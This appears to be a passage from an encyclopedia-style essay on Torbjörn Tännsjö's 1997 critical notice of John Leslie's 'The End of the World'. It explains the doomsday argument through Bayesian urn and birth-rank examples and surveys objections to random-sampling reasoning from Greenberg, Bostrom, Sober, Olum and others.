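# Torbjörn Tännsjö's "Doom Soon?" and its critique of John Leslie's doomsday argument

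## Leslie's book and the doomsday argument

*Doom soon?* (1997) is a ten-page critical notice, or long review, by the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö of John Leslie's book *The End of the World*. Tännsjö is sympathetic to the book's main thrust but criticizes it on two points. He is unconvinced by Leslie's "doomsday argument" that our early place among all humans who will ever live should raise our estimate of the risk of early extinction. He also says Leslie neglects the repugnant conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

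Leslie was a professor of philosophy at the University of Guelph in Canada when *The End of the World* (1996) came out. The book surveys what might kill everybody, argues that people underestimate the danger, and defends the view that human survival is worth caring about. The first two of its seven chapters describe the dangers, and the third judges their size. The fourth considers why anyone should want to prolong human history, the fifth and sixth state and test the doomsday argument, and the last discusses the prisoner's dilemma and nuclear revenge.

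*Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review for Times Higher Education by the Stanford electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, reproduces Leslie's long list of dangers. The list opens with the familiar risks of nuclear, biological and chemical war, the loss of the ozone layer, greenhouse warming, pollution and disease. Next come natural disasters, such as volcanic eruptions, asteroids and nearby supernovae, and man-made ones, such as accidents with genetic engineering, nanotechnology or computers, along with an unwillingness to rear children. Leslie ends both the natural and the man-made group with an entry for "something-we-know-not-what". Another heading, for risks from philosophy, covers Schopenhauer's pessimism and negative utilitarianism, the view that ethics is about reducing suffering and not about adding happiness.

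Some of the threats Leslie lists are exotic. In *The end is nigh* (1996), an article for Times Higher Education a month before the book appeared, he described how a future particle accelerator might knock the field that fills space out of its present state, creating a bubble that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. But his estimate of the risk of extinction does not depend mainly on such cases. He took the spread of nuclear weapons, new diseases and environmental collapse at least as seriously. On ordinary evidence, he put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, which he called a "guesstimate". The doomsday argument then persuaded him to raise that figure.

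### From an urn to a birth rank

The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Leslie heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler and in 1989 became the first to set it out clearly in print. The astrophysicist Richard Gott found a version independently and published it in 1993. Leslie's version starts from what we already know about the threats, whereas Gott's makes no use of that knowledge, which Bostrom counts as a crucial flaw.

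Carter was already known for the anthropic principle, that whatever we see must be compatible with our being there to see it. Leslie drew from it the further lesson that we should not think our position more exceptional than it has to be. Suppose that 100,000 technological civilisations of about equal size will evolve in the lifetime of the universe. If everyone in them believed that they lived in the earliest, only about one in 100,000 would be right. The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to our place within human history.

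The argument can be illustrated with an example from *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, Mark Greenberg's hostile review of the book in the London Review of Books. An urn holds balls numbered from 1 upwards. There are either 10 or 100 of them, and you do not know which. You draw one at random and it is ball 3. The chance of drawing that ball was 1 in 10 if the urn holds 10 balls, and 1 in 100 if it holds 100. Your draw was therefore ten times as likely if there are 10 balls, so you should now be more confident that there are 10 than you were before.

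Bayes' theorem gives the exact amount. Take the probability that you gave each hypothesis before the draw (its prior probability), multiply it by the probability of the draw if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood), and rescale the results so that they add up to one. What comes out is the posterior probability. For a hypothesis H, its only rival K and a piece of evidence E, with the upright bar meaning "given":

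P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | K) × P(K)]

If a fair coin decided which urn you got, the draw raises the probability of the 10-ball hypothesis from 50 per cent to 0.05 ÷ 0.055, or about 91 per cent. If you had been 99 per cent sure that there were 100 balls, the draw raises it from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The draw multiplies the odds by ten in both cases, so the final probability depends on the initial one.

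A common objection is that any particular ball is unlikely to be drawn, so its improbability cannot prove anything. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 1996) replies that ball 3 is evidence because it is more likely to be drawn if the urn holds 10 balls than if it holds 100. Ball 9 would have had the same effect, whereas any ball above 10 would have proved that the urn held 100.

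In the doomsday argument, people take the place of the balls. A person's birth rank is their position in the order of all human births, and for someone alive around the year 2000 it is roughly 60 billion. The two hypotheses about the urn become Doom Soon, on which humanity ends fairly soon with a small total population, and Doom Delayed, on which it lasts a long time and the total is vastly larger.

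Bostrom's chapter has a worked example. Let the final total be 200 billion on Doom Soon and 200 trillion on Doom Delayed, and suppose that these are the only possibilities. Ordinary evidence about wars, plagues and asteroids leads you to give Doom Soon a prior of 5 per cent. If you may treat yourself as a random draw from all humans, the chance of your having any particular rank is 1 in 200 billion on Doom Soon and 1 in 200 trillion on Doom Delayed. The first is 1,000 times the second. Dividing through by the larger likelihood, the theorem gives:

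P(Doom Soon | rank) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95) ≈ 0.98

The prior of 5 per cent therefore rises to about 98 per cent. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), the physicist Ken Olum goes through the same example and notes that the result is nearly certain unless the prior is around one in a thousand or less. A prior of one in a thousand rises to about even odds, and a prior of one in a million to about one in a thousand. The estimate of 60 billion hardly matters, because any rank below 200 billion produces the same shift.

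These totals count births, so converting them into dates requires an assumption about the future birth rate. If world population levelled out at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year. The remaining 140 billion births of Doom Soon would then take a little over 900 years, and those of Doom Delayed about 1.3 million years. A much smaller population would lengthen both periods.

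One step may still look suspicious, because nobody starts out ignorant of when they live and then discovers it, as one discovers the number on a ball. Leslie's answer, which Bostrom retells, is to imagine an amnesiac who knows the two hypotheses but not their own rank. Learning that the rank was above 200 billion would refute Doom Soon, so learning that it was below 200 billion must raise the probability of Doom Soon. If one result would count against a hypothesis, the opposite result must count for it. The rest of us have always had this evidence, and on Leslie's view we have failed to take it into account. Bostrom accepted this reply in 1996 but was more guarded in the later chapter, where he doubts that anyone has described a state of ignorance that fits our case, one in which we know everything relevant about the threats but nothing about our rank.

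### Leslie's own figures

Leslie's estimates of the risk are much lower than 98 per cent. In the 1996 article, the risk of extinction within five centuries rises from 5 to 40 per cent. In the book it rises to 30 per cent; in a line that Bracewell quotes, Leslie puts the chance of surviving that long at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". The increase in the article multiplies the odds of extinction by about 13 and the increase in the book by about 8, while the worked example multiplies them by 1,000.

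Leslie's picture of the future is as lopsided as Bostrom's, so it does not explain the difference. On his figures, about one in ten of all humans so far are alive now, so our position would be ordinary if the race ended soon. If it lasted for many more centuries at its present size, perhaps one in 10,000 would have lived when we did, and if it colonised the galaxy, maybe fewer than one in ten million. Putting those fractions directly into Bayes' theorem raises a 5 per cent probability of doom soon to 98 per cent or more.

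Part of the explanation is that the two results concern different hypotheses. The alternatives to extinction within five centuries include extinction after six centuries, or ten, as well as a galactic civilisation. If extinction came after six or ten centuries, the total number of humans ever born would not be much larger, so our birth rank barely helps distinguish these cases from extinction within five. Leslie also used "soon" loosely. In *'Doom soon' scenarios*, another article for Times Higher Education, it means before the colonisation of the galaxy has more than barely begun, and he judged doom in that sense quite probable.

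Leslie's estimate was 5 per cent before the doomsday argument and 30 per cent after it. He told the philosopher Quentin Smith that he went no higher because he thought the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent. Smith had asked about the figures while writing his own critical notice, *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (1998), and reports the answer in a note.

The number of balls in an urn is fixed before anyone draws. If the world is deterministic, the total number of humans is also fixed, even though nobody knows it. But if chance events that have not yet happened will decide how long humanity lasts, there may be no settled total for a birth rank to be evidence about. Olum suspects that something like this lies behind Leslie's concession. He illustrates it with an experimenter who must put people into the first ten rooms of a building before an undetermined coin toss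 decides whether she fills the other 990. She cannot give you an equal chance of every room, because when she fills the first ten she does not know whether she will use the others.

Leslie kept this concession in later work. In *Risking human extinction* (1999) he says he accepts the argument in a weakened form, because the world is probably indeterministic, and still thinks humans may have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008) he goes further and allows that in a non-deterministic world such reasoning may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion. Bostrom mentions the point in a footnote and rejects it, and if he is right, Leslie had no good reason to stop at 30 per cent.

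Leslie's 30 per cent is a judgement, not a calculated result. He did not say in his explanation to Smith how large the discount for indeterminism should be, and his figures in the article and the book, a month apart, differ by ten percentage points. Bracewell complained that after so much talk of Bayesian analysis Leslie merely reports what he "feels inclined to say", when actuaries have standard methods for combining several risks of death into one. The complaint is fair about the number, but it does less damage to the claim Leslie cared about more, that the risk is higher than we thought, whatever we thought. Leslie did not see this as a reason for despair, because disarmament or a watch for asteroids would lower the prior probability of Doom Soon, and therefore the posterior.

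### The random-sample premise

The arithmetic is undisputed, but the step that sets the chance of having a given birth rank at one divided by the total number of humans needs defending, because nobody drew you from among those humans the way somebody drew a ball from the urn.

Leslie defended the premise by writing in 1990 that, without evidence to the contrary, one should think of one's position as "fairly typical rather ...". In his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), Bostrom replaced this with a more precise rule that every observer should reason as if they were a random sample from the set of all observers. He called this the self-sampling assumption, a name that came into use only at the end of the 1990s. His 1996 paper discusses the premise without using the name. If there will be n humans in all, and they are the only observers and alike in the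 relevant ways, the assumption gives each rank from 1 to n a probability of 1/n, and any higher rank zero. The worked example used this likelihood.

Bostrom says we should reason "as if" we were random samples, without supposing that any mechanism actually assigns souls to bodies or people to centuries. He supports this assumption with examples such as one in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*. A hundred people sit in a hundred cubicles, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten painted red, and each person must guess the colour of their own cubicle. If they reason as random samples, they will all say blue, and ninety will be right. If they toss coins, about fifty will be right. Most people find the advice to say blue hard to resist, but it is much less clear whether it carries over from cubicles that all exist now to people who may never exist.

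The assumption also needs a reference class, the set of observers from which one treats oneself as randomly drawn. It is unclear whether "all humans" includes remote ancestors, or descendants whom technology has altered beyond recognition. Leslie was not troubled by this. He held that the class depends on the question, much as someone counting the red balls in an urn may decide where red shades into pink. Someone asking about the future of two-armed humans may leave out three-armed descendants, or include them if the question covers both.

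The reference class must exclude some things, such as oak trees, since nobody could have turned out to be an oak. A class that is too narrow also causes trouble. If it includes only people born in your birth week or later, you are bound to come very early in it, and by the same reasoning the world should have ended almost as soon as you were born. Leslie replied, using a suggestion from Carter, that the prior probability of the world ending in that particular week is so small that no alarming conclusion follows.

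Bostrom thinks that adjusting the prior to suit the reference class cannot work in general. Suppose you are convinced that people who know who discovered the structure of DNA will exist for exactly as long as humanity does, and you give extinction before 2100 a prior of 25 per cent. Your reference class could be all humans, or only those who know about Crick and Watson. The two classes lead to different posteriors from the same prior, and no adjustment of that prior can make both right.

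## Tännsjö's rejection of the argument and the dispute over random sampling

Tännsjö's review appeared in *Inquiry* in 1997, a year after Leslie's book. Tännsjö could accept the main thrust of the book and still reject the doomsday argument, because Leslie's practical case does not depend on it. Without the argument, Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries falls from 30 per cent back to 5 per cent, which is still a good reason to watch for asteroids and dismantle warheads.

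It is harder to say why Tännsjö rejected the argument. The abstract of the notice calls it "not convincing" but gives no reasons, and later writers add little. The PhilArchive record for the notice lists only three works that cite it: a reply by Leslie to an unnamed critic, Jesper Ryberg's encyclopedia article on the repugnant conclusion, and a 2019 paper on ethics by Simon Knutsson. That list is incomplete, since Bostrom also cites the notice in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. However, he only includes it in a footnote, among eighteen works that object to the argument, and never discusses it. The replies recommended in the footnote all date from 1996 or earlier, so none of them can be a response to Tännsjö. The objections below come from the people named with them, and attributing any of them to the notice would be a guess.

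### Leslie's reply to an unnamed critic

In December 1997, two issues after the notice, *Inquiry* published Leslie's *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*. In it, Leslie (1997) set out to answer "an intriguing new objection", which he ranked as the most interesting the doomsday argument had yet faced. Leslie does not name the objector in the abstract. The timing suggests that it was Tännsjö, but it may have been William Eckhardt, who had just published a paper on the argument in the *Journal of Philosophy* and appears in PhilArchive's list of the works Leslie cited. Someone else may also have put the objection to Leslie in conversation.

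The content of the objection is also uncertain, but Leslie's answer hints at it. He argues that people inside and outside a group can be right to hold different probabilities about it, even when neither side lacks any ordinary fact. That would be a natural reply to the complaint that the doomsday argument gives us a different estimate of humanity's prospects from the one an impartial outsider would reach.

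His example is a batch of 100 women. Someone divides them at random into a group of 95 and a group of 5, then tosses a fair coin to decide which group to call Heads and which to call Tails. An outsider should think it 50 per cent likely that the Heads group is the larger, but each woman should be 95 per cent confident that her own group is the larger. The five who are wrong have as good a reason for their confidence as the 95 who are right. Leslie found this disconcerting but wrote, "Any air of paradox must not prevent us from accepting these things."

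Bostrom argued in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?* (1999) that there is no paradox to accept, because Leslie had confused two descriptions of one group. Suppose that a woman called Chris is in the Heads group but does not know it. She should be 95 per cent sure that "my group" is the larger. But she should be only 50 per cent sure that "the Heads group" is the larger, just as the outsider is, because she does not know that the two descriptions refer to the same people.

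The paradox would not return if Chris learned the name of her group, because she and the outsider would disagree only as long as they had different information. If she learned that she was in the Heads group, she would be 95 per cent sure that it was the larger. If the outsider also learned which group she was in, his answer would depend on how he had picked her. If he had picked her at random from all 100 women, he would agree with her. If he had deliberately picked her from the larger group, he would be certain that the Heads group was the larger, and so would she once he told her how he had picked her. Anyone who was 95 per cent sure that the Heads group was the larger without knowing which group they were in would lose money by betting at those odds, because over many repetitions the Heads group is the larger only half the time.

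Bostrom did find a milder case in which people's probabilities depend on who they are. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or one person if it lands tails. One further person, the bookie, exists either way. Everyone knows the set-up and knows their own role in it. If they all reason as random samples of the people who exist, the chance of being the bookie is 1 in 11 after heads and 1 in 2 after tails. The two sides of the coin start out equally likely, so Bayes' theorem gives:

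P(heads | I am the bookie) = 1/11 ÷ (1/11 + 1/2) = 2/13, or about 15 per cent

P(heads | I am in the group) = 10/11 ÷ (10/11 + 1/2) = 20/31, or about 65 per cent

Bostrom sees no paradox in the bookie and the group disagreeing about a fair coin, because only the bookie has the evidence "I am the bookie". Neither side can profit from the disagreement by betting. Suppose each member of the group pays the bookie some amount on heads and receives a dollar on tails. A member would agree to pay at most 55 cents. The bookie, who collects from ten people on heads and pays only one on tails, would need at least 55 cents from each. At that price neither side expects to gain, and at any other price one side refuses the bet.

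Bostrom suggested that resolving Leslie's paradox lends the doomsday argument some indirect support, because a sceptic could have taken the paradox as a refutation of the random-sample premise. The support is slight, because somebody in Leslie's example divided the women at random, whereas nobody assigned us to our centuries. All 100 women also exist however the coin lands, but if Doom Soon is true, most of the people who would live under Doom Delayed never exist. The number of people does vary in the bookie example, but Bostrom calculates its probabilities from the random-sample premise, so they cannot also be evidence for it.

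### A random sample without a lottery

Mark Greenberg made the lack of a random draw central to his 1999 attack on Leslie in the London Review of Books. He argued that drawing ball 3 from an urn is evidence that it holds 10 balls rather than 100 only if every ball in the urn had an equal chance of being drawn. Suppose that any balls numbered 11 to 100 are so heavy that they sink out of reach. Ball 3 then has a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn whether the urn holds 10 balls or 100, so drawing it is not evidence for either number.

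Future people are similarly out of reach, so no one could pick a human being by a method that gives everyone who will ever live an equal chance. We pick ourselves because we happen to be at hand. Greenberg compares this to treating the people at the next table as a random sample of the population.

Leslie filled the gap with the idea that we should expect our position to be typical. Greenberg replies that typicality plays no part in the reasoning about urns. Suppose that an urn holds either 20 or 40 names and that yours is the 20th to come out. This doubles the odds that there are only 20 names, even though 20th place is in the middle of 40. Greenberg is right, and this makes Leslie's description of us as "exceptionally early" a poor guide to Leslie's own argument. But the calculation still holds, because it compares only how probable your rank is on each hypothesis.

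Greenberg also warns against inferring an individual's chances from the proportions in a population. A larger share of Floridians than of Georgians might die each year even if living in Florida lowered the risk at every age, because Florida's population is older. Similarly, he argues that even if most humans live close to humanity's end, that would not make it likely that you do.

Bostrom (2001), in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, replied that these objections concern the wrong kind of probability. The self-sampling assumption is about credence, or how confident it is rational to be, rather than physical chance. Bostrom doubts there is a well-defined chance of your having been born 60 billionth. The assumption only specifies how confident you should be that you have that rank, supposing a particular total number of humans. He considers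 the comparison of Florida and Georgia true but irrelevant.

People do hold credences of this kind without any lottery. If you have no idea what the billionth decimal digit of pi is, you should give each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten, even though no random process determined it. So the lack of a physical selection procedure does not by itself refute the doomsday argument. George Sowers later made a similar objection in the journal Mind, arguing that sampling is truly random only if every possible sample is equally probable at the time of sampling. Bostrom replied in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument* that the argument needs random sampling only in a metaphorical sense.

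But hardly anyone is ignorant of the century they live in, as they are of the digit of pi. Greenberg presses this point by arguing that anyone who thinks about their place in history must be alive at the time, so the argument leaves everyone else out of the random draw. Replying that there is nothing special about the present would not help. If you choose a square foot of England at random and find the nearest person, that person will probably be in the countryside, although most English people live in towns. Similarly, choosing a random moment in history gives people who live when the population is small a disproportionately high chance of being selected. So if now is a random time, our birth ranks are not random, although the argument requires them to be.

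Bostrom answers without claiming that now is a random time. He says that although you must be alive whenever you are thinking, you need not know when that is. The amnesiac in Leslie's example does not know, and Bostrom thinks that such a person should spread their confidence evenly over the birth ranks possible under each total number of people. If they began with even odds between totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, learning that they were number 60 billion would make them about 99.9 per cent sure of the smaller total. Someone who never forgot their rank ends up with the same information, so Bostrom concludes that they should be equally sure.

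Bostrom also answers the objection that you know too much about yourself to count as a random sample. He replies that a ball drawn at random is still a random sample after you have examined it. Before you know your nationality, you should think you are more likely to be American than Swedish, because there are more Americans. Once you learn that you were born in Stockholm, you should stop thinking so. But if you had been unsure which country was larger, finding that you were Swedish would have been some evidence that Sweden was, and learning more about your life would not cancel that evidence.

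The amnesiac example supports the premise reasonably well, but only by analogy, and Bostrom conceded in 1999 that it is "indeed problematic how such reasoning can be justified or explained". His reply to Greenberg shows that equal credence does not require a lottery, but not that people who have always known their approximate rank should have equal credence in every rank.

### Both hypotheses start from now

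Greenberg would reject the argument even if birth ranks were assigned by lottery, because he also objects to how we arrive at the two hypotheses. When experts estimate the probability of Doom Soon, they use everything known at the time, including how long humanity has lasted and how many people have lived. Both hypotheses therefore start from the present and differ only about the future. Anyone considering them is bound to be alive at that starting point, and the same would have been true in 1599. Greenberg concludes that our position cannot favour either hypothesis, and that no observation could have led to the opposite conclusion from the doomsday argument's.

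Greenberg claims that no observation could have lowered the probability of doom. Bostrom attributes this problem to the word "soon", whose meaning depends on when it is used. If the hypotheses are instead fixed totals for the number of humans who will ever live, a high enough birth rank would rule out the smaller total, so an observation could lower the probability of doom.

It does not address where the prior comes from. Suppose that experts put the probability of the smaller total at 5 per cent after allowing for the fact that humanity has reached its 60 billionth birth. Feeding your birth rank into Bayes' theorem then looks like counting the same fact twice. A defender could reply that the experts used only the fact that there have been 60 billion births, not the fact that you are one of those 60 billion people. But an estimate of what will happen from today onwards already assumes that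 the person making it is here today. The argument needs the probability that someone would give if they knew all about the bombs and the viruses but had no idea of their own place in history. Bostrom says that the prior should come from an ordinary assessment of the threats to survival, the same one that people who reject the argument would use. But those people know what year it is, so Greenberg's objection still has force on this point.

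### People who might never have existed

Greenberg's most difficult objection concerns who would have existed if the total had been smaller. Drawing ball 3 favours a 10-ball urn over a 100-ball urn only if ball 3 would certainly have been among the 10. Suppose instead that the 10-ball urn could hold any 10 of the balls numbered from 1 to 100. Ball 3 then has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the urn and, if it is there, a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn. The overall chance is 1 in 100, the same as for the 100-ball urn, so drawing ball 3 is not evidence of how many balls there are.

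Greenberg turns this into a dilemma for Leslie, and Bostrom's totals make it easy to calculate. Suppose that your place in history is random, so that you could have been any of the 200 trillion people of Doom Delayed. Only one in 1,000 of those people would exist on Doom Soon. Your chance of existing and also having your actual rank would be:

On Doom Soon: 1/1,000 × 1/200 billion = 1/200 trillion

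On Doom Delayed: 1 × 1/200 trillion = 1/200 trillion

The two are equal, so your rank is no evidence for either hypothesis. If instead the first 200 billion people would be the same individuals whatever happened after them, you were certain to exist with your rank under both hypotheses, so your rank is again no evidence for either. Greenberg concludes that the argument fails in both cases.

Leslie answered that the only relevant probability is that of finding yourself in the twentieth century, given that you were born human at all. Greenberg challenged this in a public exchange, and Leslie replied that other possible histories do not matter. You exist in the actual one, he said, and if many billions of people are still to come, your place in it is exceptionally early, whether or not you could have been born later. Greenberg thinks this begs the question. If you could not have been born at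 any other time, then saying that you are unlikely to be so early just means that a vast future population is unlikely, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Bostrom defends much the same position as Leslie, but more carefully. The self-sampling assumption does not imply that you could have been Leonardo da Vinci, or anyone else. It samples only from people who actually exist at some time, not from merely possible people. The calculation takes your existence as given before it considers your rank, so the factor of 1 in 1,000 never appears. Bostrom supports this by noting that merely possible people never treat themselves as samples of anything. He adds that although amnesia can leave you unsure which person you are, nothing could leave you unsure whether you exist.

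This shows that the doomsday argument does not contradict itself, contrary to Greenberg's claim. You can take your existence for granted and still be uncertain of your rank. You could never discover your own non-existence, but that does not settle whether you ought to take your existence for granted. Bostrom says that critics of the self-sampling assumption must show that it gives unacceptable results and explain what is wrong with the arguments for it, and ideally should offer a better rule. He complains that Greenberg did none of this. These are demanding requirements for a book review, and Bostrom himself considers the doomsday argument inconclusive.

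Using the factor of 1 in 1,000 amounts to accepting what Bostrom calls the self-indication assumption, that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Bostrom rejects this assumption because it has strange consequences in other cases. If it is correct, it exactly cancels the doomsday argument.

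## Other ways of resisting Leslie's argument

The arithmetic of the doomsday argument is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of its assumptions. One way to do this, already in print when Tännsjö wrote, is to adopt the self-indication assumption. Its supporters agree that we should reason as random samples of humanity, but think Leslie left out the evidence of our own existence. The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks suggested something like this assumption in 1992, although Bostrom, in his annotated *Preprint archive*, calls Dieks "a closet supporter" who would "vigorously deny" it. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, then worked out how the assumption cancels the doomsday argument.

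In the worked example, Doom Delayed has 1,000 times as many people as Doom Soon. If your existence favours each hypothesis in proportion to its population, it multiplies the odds of Doom Delayed by 1,000:

P(Doom Soon | I exist) = 0.05 × 1 ÷ (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1,000) ≈ 0.00005

Your birth rank is 1,000 times as likely on Doom Soon, so taking it into account gives:

P(Doom Soon | I exist, rank) = 0.05 × 1 × 1 ÷ (0.05 × 1 × 1 + 0.95 × 1,000 × 0.001) = 0.05

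The prior of 5 per cent comes back, and it would do so for any two totals larger than your rank.

Kopf and colleagues compare this to two roads, one with few houses and one with many. If the roads have 10 and 1,000 houses, a house picked at random from all 1,010 is about 99 per cent likely to be on the longer road. If you then learn that it is the third from the north end, the roads become equally likely, because each has one house in that position.

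Both roads exist, however, whereas at most one of Doom Soon and Doom Delayed will come true. Bostrom accepts the same reasoning when all the people exist, and applies it to a universe known to contain a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion each. Someone who does not know which kind humanity belongs to should end up with the ordinary estimate of its prospects. Leslie saw no need to count the other civilisations, but the main dispute is whether people who merely might have existed count in the same way as real ones. Kopf and colleagues admit they have not proved the doomsday argument "absolutely wrong", and quote Leslie's complaint that their approach treats us as "once immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied".

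Olum tries to resist the argument without appealing to the souls. Suppose that God tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people on heads or 1,000 on tails, each in a numbered room. On Leslie and Bostrom's view, the occupants should give heads a probability of 50 per cent before they look at their numbers, and 99 per cent if they then see a number of 10 or lower. On Olum's, they should give heads 1 per cent before looking and 50 per cent if they see such a number.

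Olum decides between these answers by imagining an experimenter with a large pool of volunteers. She tosses a coin and calls 10 of them if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. If she chooses them at random, being called is strong evidence of tails. If she has promised you a place however the coin lands, being called is no evidence either way. Leslie's answer is right only for someone with such a promise, and she cannot promise a place to all 1,000 people, because she calls only 10 if the coin lands heads. God's coin toss treats everyone alike, so Olum thinks it must resemble the random call.

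Olum also points out an oddity in Bostrom's view. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces fewer. On Bostrom's reasoning, the probability of heads before anyone looks at a room number is 50 per cent as long as heads produces at least one person, but zero if it produces none. These are good arguments, but a volunteer who is never called still exists and can notice not being called, unlike the merely possible people whom Bostrom leaves out.

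### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to the self-indication assumption is a story set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which they find equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the second theory implies a trillion times as many observers and is therefore already a trillion times more likely.

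Birth ranks cannot cancel this shift, because nobody knows how many observers elsewhere in the universe came before us. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argued that the doomsday argument works even without that knowledge, but Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, defended Bostrom against him. Bostrom adds that if the universe is infinite and has infinitely many observers on one theory, but is finite on the other, the assumption would make you certain of the infinite theory without any empirical evidence.

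Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories were equally likely before anyone counted observers, but he suggests that they might not have been. Suppose that a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, and you refuse. You would also refuse if he offered ten million, so you must think the chance that he would pay is less than one in ten million. For you to keep refusing as he offers more, your confidence that he will pay must fall at least in proportion to the offer. Perhaps confidence in a theory should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would make the two theories equally likely once observers are counted.

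Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), reply that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. Scientists who value simplicity want few independent assumptions and do not mind large amounts of matter. Bostrom and Ćirković also change the story so that the two universes are the same size, but one is a trillion times more densely populated. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars to one thousand on the crowded universe and loses when the experiment favors the other. Because the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, he still thinks the crowded universe is a million times more likely, and he bets again.

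Olum could avoid this by penalising theories for their number of observers instead of their size. But that penalty would cancel the effect of the self-indication assumption and restore the doomsday argument, so he has to accept the philosopher's conclusion.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) make the opposite choice in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They multiply the probability that somebody with exactly your memories exists by the probability that you are that person, out of everyone who exists. In a universe with more observers, somebody like you is more likely to exist, but you are less likely to be that observer. The two effects cancel, so the calculation doesn't favor a larger universe.

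Birth ranks are different, because only one human can have yours. Adding later humans does not make it more likely that somebody with your memories and rank exists, but the probability of being that person still falls as the total number of humans rises. Brewer and colleagues therefore keep the doomsday shift. They call its effect mild, but in the worked example it is the usual factor of 1,000.

### Sober's coin collectors and philosophers

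The philosopher of science Elliott Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), rejects the random-sample premise. Leslie had defended his urn analogy by pointing out that we also use urns to reason about careless drivers and stray arrows. Sober answers that an urn can represent the real tendencies of drivers and archers, but nothing has a tendency to place people in history. A defender can reply, as Bostrom did to Sowers, that the sampling is only metaphorical.

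Sober goes further than Greenberg by arguing that the premise makes false predictions. If your place in a species' history is random, it will on average fall halfway through, so you should turn up earlier in species that die out sooner. Sober applies this reasoning to organisations, since a person can join several of them but can belong to only one species. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child, an orchestra as a teenager, a sailing club when he came to Wisconsin and later the American Philosophical Association. If they all began at the same time and all still exist, he says, Leslie's reasoning predicts that the coin collectors will disband before the philosophers. The same reasoning should apply to the cities people visit and the magazines they read.

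Sober collected no data on this, but he expects readers to agree that no such pattern exists, except where joining something starts a time bomb that later destroys it.

He is surely right about the organisations, but Leslie's premise does not predict the pattern. Suppose that a society is 100 years old and will last for either 200 years in all or 2,000. If you joined at a random point in its life, the chance that you joined in any particular year is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000. The first chance is ten times the second whether you joined in the 10th year or the 90th, so joining early is no more a sign of a short life than joining late. An early date would matter only when compared with a date after the shorter-lived society had ended, and Sober excludes such dates by requiring every organisation to exist today.

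Sober has better evidence against Gott's version of the argument, which implies that old species will probably outlast young ones. The biologist Leigh Van Valen found in 1973 that, within various groups of organisms, a genus or family's risk of dying out does not depend on its age. Gott's method does better with Broadway shows. A referee for Sober's paper checked Gott's list of the 44 shows running in 1993, of which 38 had closed by the start of 2002. The date of the list fell in the first half of 20 of those runs and the second half of 18, about what random sampling would produce. Leslie does not need to decide whether humanity's survival follows the pattern of species or of Broadway shows, because he starts from ordinary evidence about the threats humanity faces.

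### What growth adds

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Reasoning about doom* (2024), a blog post by a philosopher who teaches the doomsday argument, is about that ordinary evidence. He complains that the usual presentations start from two hypotheses with equal priors and then use only the birth rank. Suppose you know only that a colony of bacteria has doubled every hour for the last few days and now numbers 100 million. You would expect it to keep growing, at least for a while. The past growth of the human population is likewise evidence for futures with many more people. Schwarz grants that we have other evidence that this growth will stop, and finds it very hard to say what all the evidence together supports.

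He also objects to considering only two possible totals. If every total from 1 to 10^100 has the same prior probability, then after you take your birth rank into account, each total is 1,000 times as probable as one 1,000 times larger. But there are far more large totals than small ones, so a total of exactly 100 billion is about as probable as a total within 500 of 100 trillion. With these priors, the probability that more than half of all humans have already lived is only about 0.3 per cent.

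Bostrom had answered a similar argument by Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver. He thinks it absurd to treat every total as equally likely, since a final population between 100 billion and 500 billion is far more probable than one in an equally wide range around 10^20. Evidence about growth belongs in the prior, along with everything else known about humanity's prospects. Suppose that the probability of Doom Soon starts at 5 per cent and that growth divides the odds by ten. The birth rank still multiplies those odds by 1,000, which raises the probability to about 84 per cent instead of 98. Schwarz's point therefore weakens the conclusion without challenging the update on birth rank.

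Schwarz seems to recognise this, because he proposes a version of the argument that avoids his own objections. In this version, someone has built a device that will destroy humanity if a certain unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure millions of years of interplanetary survival if it is odd. Here there are only two possibilities, each with a prior of one half, and past growth has no bearing on the digit. Yet if we are random samples of all humans, our early birth ranks make it almost certain that the digit is even. Schwarz calls this conclusion "seemingly unreasonable" and offers no solution.

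### Whether distant descendants count

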